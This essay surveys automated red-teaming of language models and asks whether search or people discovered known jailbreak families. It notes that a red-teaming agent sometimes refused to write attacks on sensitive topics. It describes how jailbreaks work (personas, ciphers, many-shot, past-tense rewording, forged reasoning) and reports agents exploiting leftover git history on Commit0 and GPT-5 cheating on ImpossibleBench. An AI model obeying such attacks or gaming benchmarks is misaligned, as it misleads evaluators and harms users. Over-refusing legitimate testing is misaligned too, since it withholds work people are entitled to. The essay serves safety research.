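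Query-Category Iteration searches without training a model. It keeps the five requests that have drawn the worst responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists the attributes they share. The program then tries new requests with all, some or none of those attributes. Suppose all five requests are for numbered lists about prison. If requests for lists about other topics draw harmless responses, they won't enter the top five, and the search will focus more on the topic than the format. Each search settles quickly on an area near its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 in parallel.

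### How much the search improves on random sampling

Rahn and colleagues used 12 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, including rules against sexism, support for illegal behaviour and claims to have a body. They report examples from seven models and numerical comparisons for four. Each method could send the target 102,400 requests, enough to test 6,400 categories. The table shows the average score of the best category found.

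| Principle and target | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy, GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Illegal activity, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Religious discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Religious discrimination, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

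Both methods also beat random sampling on the other nine principles, which Rahn and colleagues tested on Llama. Query-Category Iteration needed fewer requests to find good categories, but Category-Level RL usually did slightly better by the end.

However, the filter was off for this comparison, so many of the winning categories contain requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. In the best category that Category-Level RL found for abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, the requests told the model to be hostile, and it insulted the user in Spanish. The methods are mainly meant to find failures on innocent requests, and the table therefore doesn't show how much faster they do that. The same scorer guided the search and measured the results, so some of the gain may come from the scorer's mistakes.

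### Unexpected triggers

With the filter on, the search found some categories that a tester would be unlikely to think of. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule or wipe out humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology. Rahn and colleagues report that such answers are far more likely when the request is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools. When asked for "grey market" car businesses, which are unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and giving stolen cars the cloned identities of legally owned ones.

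Some failures seem to depend on a combination of attributes. When asked in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints, Claude 3.5 Haiku complained about migrants in 29% of its responses. Rahn and colleagues replaced each of the request's four attributes with five alternatives, such as another language or city, and the rate fell every time. A grid with separate cells for languages and topics might have missed this combination.

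*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray et al., 2026) describes one possible cause. Developers train models on separate batches of data, and the models learn accidental links between the features of a batch and a way of responding. For example, if most of the Chinese timelines in a model's training data came from science fiction, the model might answer a serious question about the future with a story. *Chunky Post-Training* uses a simpler search over categories to find responses that would suit a different kind of request.

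Some of the reported failures are debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 recalled childhood holidays in a casual essay about the Spring Festival, which broke the rule against claiming a life history, but a user who asks for such an essay may well want a first-person narrator. Llama wrote bigoted advertisements when asked for ones that authentically reflected the social attitudes of the 1950s. The scorer applies a principle to a request and response, but it can't determine whether the principle should cover fiction.

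The search found what triggered violations of 12 principles that people had named. It is still more open than Rainbow Teaming's grid, because a category can combine any attributes that someone can put into words, including tense. But a harmful response that breaks none of the principles doesn't count. The generators also learned only from opening messages, so the search can't find failures that develop over a long conversation or while an agent is using tools.

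### Investigator agents and rare tendencies

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starts from a described behaviour and trains a model, called an investigator, to write prompts that elicit it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats this as working backwards from an effect to its likely causes. A good investigator should write each prompt in proportion to:

how common the prompt is × how often it produces the behaviour

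Suppose prompt A makes up one in 1,000 ordinary prompts and produces the behaviour 10% of the time, while prompt B makes up one in a million and produces it 90% of the time. Multiplying each prompt's frequency by its success rate gives 0.0001 for A and 0.0000009 for B, so the investigator should write A about 111 times as often as B, whereas a search based on success rate alone would choose B.

Training begins with a reverse model, which learns to guess the prompt from the response. Reinforcement learning then favours prompts that make the target more likely to produce the behaviour. To keep the prompts diverse, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* adds rounds of training based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method. Each round pushes the investigator towards prompts it was unlikely to write in earlier rounds.

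Eliciting a behaviour from a model doesn't always reveal a tendency of that model. In one example in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, the prompt asks the target to continue a text about a speaker who can't let go of their possessions. The target writes in the voice of someone who hoards old receipts, as the prompt requested.

Very rare behaviours are also hard to search for. If one prompt produces a behaviour once in 10,000 responses and another once in 1,000, ten responses to each will probably contain no examples, so the investigator won't learn that the second prompt elicits the behaviour more often. According to a talk on *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce addresses this by sampling from a separate proposal model and using the results to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, which it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO.

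The standard way to construct such a bound is to have the proposal model write responses that show the behaviour, then check how likely the target was to write them. If every response *y* that it writes shows the behaviour, then:

log(probability of the behaviour) ≥ average of [log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

Here *p* is the target's probability of writing *y*, and *q* is the proposal model's. Suppose the proposal model writes two such responses equally often, and the target's probabilities for them are 0.0004 and 0.0001. The bound is √(0.0008 × 0.0002), or 0.0004, slightly below the responses' combined probability of 0.0005. The investigator can now improve a prompt even if the target has never shown the behaviour in a test.

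Transluce says in a summary for 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* that it used the bound to train investigators to write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen. Testers need access to the target's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't show how often users will encounter the behaviour.

### A catalogue of odd behaviour

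Transluce's later project, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One of its two search methods evolves prompts using the target model's internals, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and Nemotron 3 Ultra suggested that two friends seal a promise by cutting themselves.

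Some of the prompts are less natural than they look. Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout, but the user's message mentioned being on hands and knees and "getting so dirty". A search that keeps the prompts that produce failures would tend to select that kind of innuendo.

The search also exploited gaps in the rubrics, the lists of yes-or-no questions that the judge followed. An early version of the self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as a failure. People labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a model revised the rubrics until the judge's verdicts consistently matched those labels. This makes false alarms less likely, but the judge can still count only behaviours that have a rubric.

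Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many new responses to the prompts they had found, and measured failure rates from about 1% to nearly 100%. This step is important because a search selects prompts that may have failed only by chance. If 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time, testing each one once will produce about ten failures, and each of those ten prompts will appear to fail every time. The 1,300 patterns are groups of similar prompts, and some of them probably share a cause.

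### A model that invents the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, specify no harm or behaviour at all. One model, called the scientist, invents tasks for the target:

1. The scientist sees some earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new type of task as a short program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring rule. It can revise the program several times after seeing the target's results.
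3. The program finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
4. The target attempts the task five times, and the archive records whether it usually succeeds or fails.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 tasks in 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents per task kept. People judged 92% of the tasks valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less so on very difficult tasks.

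The scientist writes a scoring rule for each task, so the search isn't limited to one judge's list of harms, but the rule can be wrong. In one published failure, GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues count as failing to follow simple instructions. However, the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a case-sensitive program would have given the same answer.

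About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end of the run, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o had more abilities and failures to find. It could also mean that GPT-4o readily accepts variations as new. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with the same target and novelty checker, the search kept 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice as many tasks as before. The count therefore depends heavily on which model is the scientist, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several. Most of the published failures are mistakes in reasoning or following instructions, and a response that solved a puzzle but insulted the user would probably not count as a failure.

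### Comparing records of what agents did

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of records of AI agents at work, such as those from several models attempting the same benchmark, and shows people what is unusual about each group. It doesn't generate tests or define what counts as a failure.

A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out names specific to the project. The program turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each point on the map it calculates:

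difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

If one model's density at a point is 0.08 and the other models average 0.01, the difference is 0.07, and the map highlights that area. A reviewer can click the points there to read the original actions. The program can also suggest an order of review that favours highlighted areas and avoids actions close to those already read.

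On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 highlighted a cluster of actions where the agent searched the project's stored history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code there, and the agent was copying it. After they removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. The smaller drops would then be two tasks each, and some of that could be chance.

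Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0, but agents had already exploited the same kind of flaw in SWE-bench, another programming benchmark. A routine check for leftover history would have caught both. Hodoscope found a new instance of a known kind of failure without being told to look for one.

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to rediscover the SWE-bench flaw and several ways in which GPT-5 cheated on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The ImpossibleBench result is weaker evidence of discovery because two of the three researchers had helped create that benchmark and knew what cheating on it looked like.

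They measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repeats.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Its central idea, comparing groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the results without the comparison also varied widely. On the other two benchmarks, reviewing the densest clusters first worked almost as well.

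Comparing groups can also miss failures, because no group stands out if every model cheats equally often, and a single incident may be too rare to form a cluster. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* makes rare failures easier to find by comparing a model before and after a stage of training and exaggerating the difference. If training raises the log-odds of a bad response from −7 to −5, its probability rises from about 0.1% to 0.7%. Adding twice that increase to −5 gives −1, or 27%, which a small test would reveal. Testers then have to measure how often the real model behaves this way.

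### What each method fixes in advance

| Method | What people choose | What the search supplies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive red-teaming | Principles and a collection of past requests | Kinds of request that lead to violations | Harms that break no listed principle |
| Investigator agents | A description of the behaviour | Prompts that elicit it | Behaviours nobody has described |
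| Automated Capability Discovery | A format for tasks and the instruction to find interesting ones | Tasks and scoring rules | Problems that a task's scoring rule ignores |
| Hodoscope | Groups of records to compare | Unusual clusters of actions | Failures that are very rare or equally common in every group |

Hodoscope is the most open to failures nobody has named, because people judge the behaviour after seeing it. But it can only analyse what agents have already done, so it depends on other methods to provoke rare failures. Testers could run it on the responses to many realistic requests, describe any worrying cluster, and then use an investigator or a category search to find what triggers that behaviour.

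Turning a discovery into a rule for an automatic judge can make the judge worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope to the judges' instructions for ImpossibleBench. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of cheating caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, perhaps because GPT-5.4-mini focused on the examples and missed other kinds of cheating.

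Finding a failure also requires recognizing it when it appears. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in SWE-bench's stored history, Claude called this a routine step in an investigation. It recognized the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

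## Which attack families were found by people and which by search

So far, people have found most of the best-known kinds of jailbreak. If search regularly found new kinds of failure, it should have found some of these first, so the history of jailbreaks is another way to judge automated search.

### Assigning credit

An attack may involve a person with an idea, a model that writes the prompts and a program that selects the best ones. The rule here is to credit whoever first settled on the feature that makes the attack work:

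- People found the family if somebody chose the feature and then tried it, even if a program applied it to many requests.
- People using a search found it if they designed the procedure but needed the search to supply the wording.
- A search found it if the program arrived at a feature that was absent from its instructions, seeds and stored examples.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose to put requests in the past tense and used a language model to reword them, so this attack counts as found by people. An attack that people found still counts as theirs if it is automated later. For example, people first described gradual escalation, though testing toolkits now run it automatically.

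*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists several strategies that people devised: using low-resource languages (Yong and colleagues), ciphers (Yuan and colleagues) and very long prompts (Anil and colleagues). *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites Russinovich and colleagues for gradual escalation. Hughes, Price and colleagues described random resampling under the name best-of-N jailbreaking.

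Two of the table's entries come from newer systems. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads research papers and writes code for new attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker model trained at OpenAI found an attack that uses forged reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell developed the same attack themselves in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

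| Family | How it works | No later than | Source | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play personas | The model speaks as a character who ignores its rules | 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues | People |
| Optimized suffixes | A search adds a string that makes the model more likely to agree | 2023 | Zou and colleagues | People using a search |
| Low-resource languages | The request is in a language with little safety training | 2024 | Yong and colleagues | People |
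| Ciphers | The request is in a code that the model can read | 2024 | Yuan and colleagues | People |
| Many-shot prompting | A long prompt contains many invented examples of an assistant complying | 2024 | Anil and colleagues | People |
| Gradual escalation | A conversation moves from harmless questions to harmful ones | 2024 | Russinovich and colleagues | People |
| Past-tense rewording | The request asks how people used to do something | 2024 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | People |
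| Random resampling | A program tries random variations of a request until one works | 2025 | Hughes and colleagues | People using a search |
| Verse | The request takes the form of a poem | 2025 | Zhou and colleagues | Unsettled |
| Forged reasoning | The text imitates the model's own reasoning | 2026 | Ye and colleagues; Wallace and colleagues | People and a search, separately |

The years are those of the versions that later papers cite, so some of these attacks probably circulated earlier.

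### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues call DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that a Reddit user posted in 2022, one of the earliest known jailbreaks. The malevolent character in Ganguli and colleagues' paper is older, since it predates the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot DAN was written for.

The date for many-shot prompting depends on whether it counts as a separate family from earlier attacks that used only a few examples. In a 2023 paper, Wei, Wang and Wang used a few examples of compliance to weaken refusals. Anil and colleagues later used far more, which became possible once models could accept longer prompts.

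The evidence for the verse entry is thin. A language model wrote the code for one of AutoRedTeamer's attacks, which draws on obscure cultural references. The code lists nine literary styles for the attack to imitate, including epic and court poetry. Zhou and colleagues didn't test verse separately, and a user could easily have tried it years earlier.

People alone found six of the ten attack families. Forged reasoning is the only family that can reasonably be credited to a search, and only in part.

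### A library that starts empty

AutoDAN-Turbo is designed to discover attack strategies from scratch. When one attempt scores higher than another, a language model describes what changed, and the program saves the description as a strategy. The model's prompt includes the existing strategies and an instruction not to repeat them. In later attempts, the program gives the attacker strategies that helped after similar responses from the target model.

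The library ended up with 73 strategies when Gemma 7B was the attacker and 56 when Llama 3 70B was. Averaged across eight target models, the attacks succeeded on 56% of HarmBench requests with Gemma and 58% with Llama, compared with 33% for Rainbow Teaming.

The attacks worked, but the 73 strategies are not all new families, because Liu and colleagues define a strategy as any added text that raises the score. Their featured example combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users. Advertisers have long used this combination, and false authority was already one of the styles supplied to Rainbow Teaming.

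The number of strategies also depended heavily on which model was the attacker. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B as the attacker, then let the program keep learning against seven target models. The library never grew with the same attacker, but it grew to between 23 and 35 strategies with six others. Although the library was built from scratch, these attackers' training data may have described some of the strategies, because people had been posting jailbreaks online since 2022.

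In another experiment, Liu and colleagues waited until the program had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, then gave it seven from published papers, including ciphers and ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). The library grew by 12 to 14 strategies, so the program added at least five of its own, presumably by combining new strategies with old ones. When the program received the same seven at the start, with no others to combine them with, its final library was only seven to nine strategies larger than without them.

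The late additions also raised the attack success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. The largest gain is doubtful because its starting rate is given as 73.8%, but the paper's main results list that rate as 83.8%. Even so, when the search stalled, its library still lacked effective strategies that people had already published.

### An agent that reads the literature

AutoRedTeamer starts with four attacks that Zhou and colleagues call human-based. One is PAIR, although a language model writes its prompts. The others are a collection of human-written jailbreaks, a prompt by an expert known as Pliny the Prompter, and ArtPrompt, which hides words in ASCII art.

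The agent searches a database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each method for novelty and reported success. It then writes code for the promising ones, tests them on a small set of requests and revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. It can also propose its own attacks by combining ideas from several papers.

*AutoRedTeamer* reports eight additions in its main text but lists 13 in an appendix. Few-shot prompting and past-tense rewording come directly from papers it names. Nine more rewrite the request, for example through role play, false authority or historical scenarios, and several of these come from Rainbow Teaming. Zhou and colleagues label only two additions as novel, one that turns the request into an encoded puzzle and one that moves it into a different language or culture. These look like variants of attacks that use ciphers and low-resource languages,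 though only testing them against fixes for those older attacks could confirm that they exploit the same weaknesses.

| Attacks available | Success rate against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| The four starting attacks | 75% |
| The agent's additions | 78% |
| All of them | 82% |

People also invented most of the attacks the agent added, so these figures mainly show that it is good at collecting published ideas and turning them into working code, not that it matches human inventors. This is useful because a tester with a fixed set of attacks soon falls behind.

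The attack based on cultural references is better evidence of invention. Alone, it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 31% for past-tense rewording. But Pliny's prompt alone succeeded 63% of the time, and the best pair of attacks, at 83%, was Pliny's prompt with ArtPrompt, both of which were in the library from the start.

### Collecting what users have already tried

WildTeaming (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) mined tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots. A program can combine these tactics at random to make new attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the resulting dataset contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. If the order of the tactics matters, there are 50,500 × 13,311², or about 8.9 trillion, ways to combine one request with two tactics.

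Nearly all of these combinations are new, but users invented the tactics in them, so any family found this way counts as found by people. Mining can't find a tactic that nobody has tried, but it is a good way to find families that no researcher has described. Millions of people use chatbots, and someone who stumbles on a trick has little reason to write a paper about it.

Researchers at the bank Capital One replaced the random choice with a small learning program. It predicts which combinations will succeed, tries some of them and updates its predictions. In runs of 10,000 trials, it more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate against three open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that the successful attacks on Llama 3 70B fell into nine families of tactics, mostly fictional framing, role play, disguised wording and false claims of legitimacy. These families matched WildTeaming's existing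 categories, so learning made the search more efficient without taking it beyond what users had supplied.

### Forged reasoning, found twice

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning against several defender models that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of an OpenAI production model. People set GPT-Red's goals, such as leaking simulated private data, and decided where it could insert text, such as one search result. GPT-Red could test drafts on a defender before submitting its final attempt.

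Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it produced a search result that read like the defender's own reasoning, including an invented policy that permitted the leak. The defender treated this as its own earlier conclusion and sent the data. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and acknowledge that Ye and colleagues found it at about the same time. It is not clear from either paper who found it first.

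The case that GPT-Red found this attack through search is strong because its training rewarded only success, and the attack became common only late in training. The attacker could sometimes read a full record of the defender's behaviour, which may have shown it what to imitate. But it started from GPT-5.5, so it may also have learned about related attacks from that model's training data.

Ye and colleagues arrived at the attack by theorizing that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, even though labels mark each part as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. If so, a model should trust text that imitates its reasoning as it trusts its own thoughts. They tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models had complied with at most 4% of the requests when asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks, but forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time.

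Absurd arguments, such as the claim that a request was acceptable because of the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded more to the style than to the argument.

This explanation makes it less certain that forged reasoning is a new failure class. Earlier attacks had imitated system instructions or made up earlier assistant replies. If all of these attacks, including forged reasoning, work because the text sounds authoritative, a single fix might stop them all. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model's activations represented injected text as coming from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. This result supports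 a common cause but doesn't show that a single fix would work.

OpenAI's repairs don't settle the question either. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in several groups left out of training. But OpenAI chose these groups by attack strength and task type rather than by attack family. A better test would be to train a model to resist fake system messages, then check whether it also resists forged reasoning.

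GPT-Red's variety depended partly on having many opponents. In preliminary runs with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed on the other defenders, so the attacker had learned to exploit differences between models. This is better evidence of variety than different wording would be, but nobody counted how many separate weaknesses the attacks exploited.

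Some of GPT-Red's other successful attacks used familiar ideas in new settings. In one, it faked data that identified the sender as an administrator, and so got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an item to $0.50.

### Agents that write the search program

In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved the programs that search for optimized suffixes. An agent read the code and results of 33 published methods, wrote a new version, tested it and repeated the process. Its best method got past the safety filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Methods developed on the task of forcing small models to print random tokens also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of these succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the strongest tuned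 baseline.

Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm and describes the few new ideas as mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. One of these, iterated local search, adapts a general technique that was in a textbook by 2003.

The agents also relied heavily on the earlier methods. On the random-token task, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 (a probability of about 89% for the target text) with the full library, but only to 2.12 (about 12%) when it started with GCG alone and had internet access. Much of its progress in the second case came from another published method it found online.

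These are better searches within an existing family, since every result is still an optimized suffix. Other agents have more freedom. *AutoRISE* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the whole program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps each change that improves the score. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a system studies agents in commercial use and stores the weaknesses it finds as reusable concepts. These concepts gave an average success rate of 47.0% on held-out tasks, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search. The concepts are therefore useful beyond the cases that produced them, though these results don't show whether any of them was new to people.

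### Why the record favours people

People had a head start because users began trading jailbreaks as soon as capable chatbots became public, while automated attackers trained on the scale of GPT-Red appeared only in 2026. A search gets no credit for easy ideas that people have already published, even if it would have found them unaided. People also made far more attempts, since millions of users were experimenting while only a few research groups were running searches. The tally of six families for people and a shared one for search is therefore weak evidence of their relative ability.

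Attacks found by search are also less likely to get a name. A person who notices that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's refusal can put that idea in a paper's title. A search returns thousands of successful prompts, and someone has to work out what they have in common. AutoDAN-Turbo named its 73 strategies automatically, but nobody has checked whether any of them should count as an attack family. Optimized suffixes had been known for two years before Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how they work inside a model.

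Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that are easy to describe. An attack that needs a particular combination of tone, topic and formatting may be just as dangerous as a cipher, but it is harder to sum up. AI companies may keep some attacks private, whether people or programs found them.

A bias in the other direction can arise when an attacker model reproduces an idea from its training data and its developers mistake it for a discovery. Researchers could limit both this bias and the head start by using an attacker whose training data end before a family was first described. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2024 that came up with past-tense rewording would deserve credit for an independent discovery.

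### Comparing people and programs directly

Direct contests between people and programs avoid the head start, but they are hard to make fair. Nasr and colleagues note that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners who submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average entry understates what skilled people can do. Counting success per attempt understates what a program can do, because it may need far more attempts but find more weaknesses in less time.

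The comparison in *GPT-Red* has the first of these problems. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's attacks did about as well as the average human attack when it had no access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red's attacks did best. This is good evidence that GPT-Red beats a typical competitor at a given task, but it doesn't show how GPT-Red compares with the best competitors.

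Replaying old attacks is an even weaker comparison, because it leaves out human experts' ability to adapt. In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, a standard set of human-written jailbreaks succeeded against one version of GPT-4 Turbo only 2.6% of the time, less often than the plain requests (9.3%), while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 83.8% of the time. OpenAI had probably trained the model to recognize well-known jailbreaks by then, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo could adapt its attacks. Similarly, GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but the people who wrote them had no chance to revise them for the new model.

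Working red-teamers have been cautious about automation. Of the 15 interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

The tools have improved quickly since those interviews. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. It ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% succeeded. The agent's co-creator, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that nobody had formally compared it with human experts. Dheekonda thought that skilled people were still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and attacking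 new kinds of system with little history to learn from. The agent also sometimes refused to write attacks on sensitive topics, where testing matters most, because the model behind it treated them as harmful.

Wallace and colleagues make a similar exception, noting that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. The contests so far couldn't show this advantage because they gave people and automated search the same scenarios and goals and counted successes. A contest to measure it would let each side choose what to attack and how, then test whether fixes for the attacks one side found also stopped the other side's.
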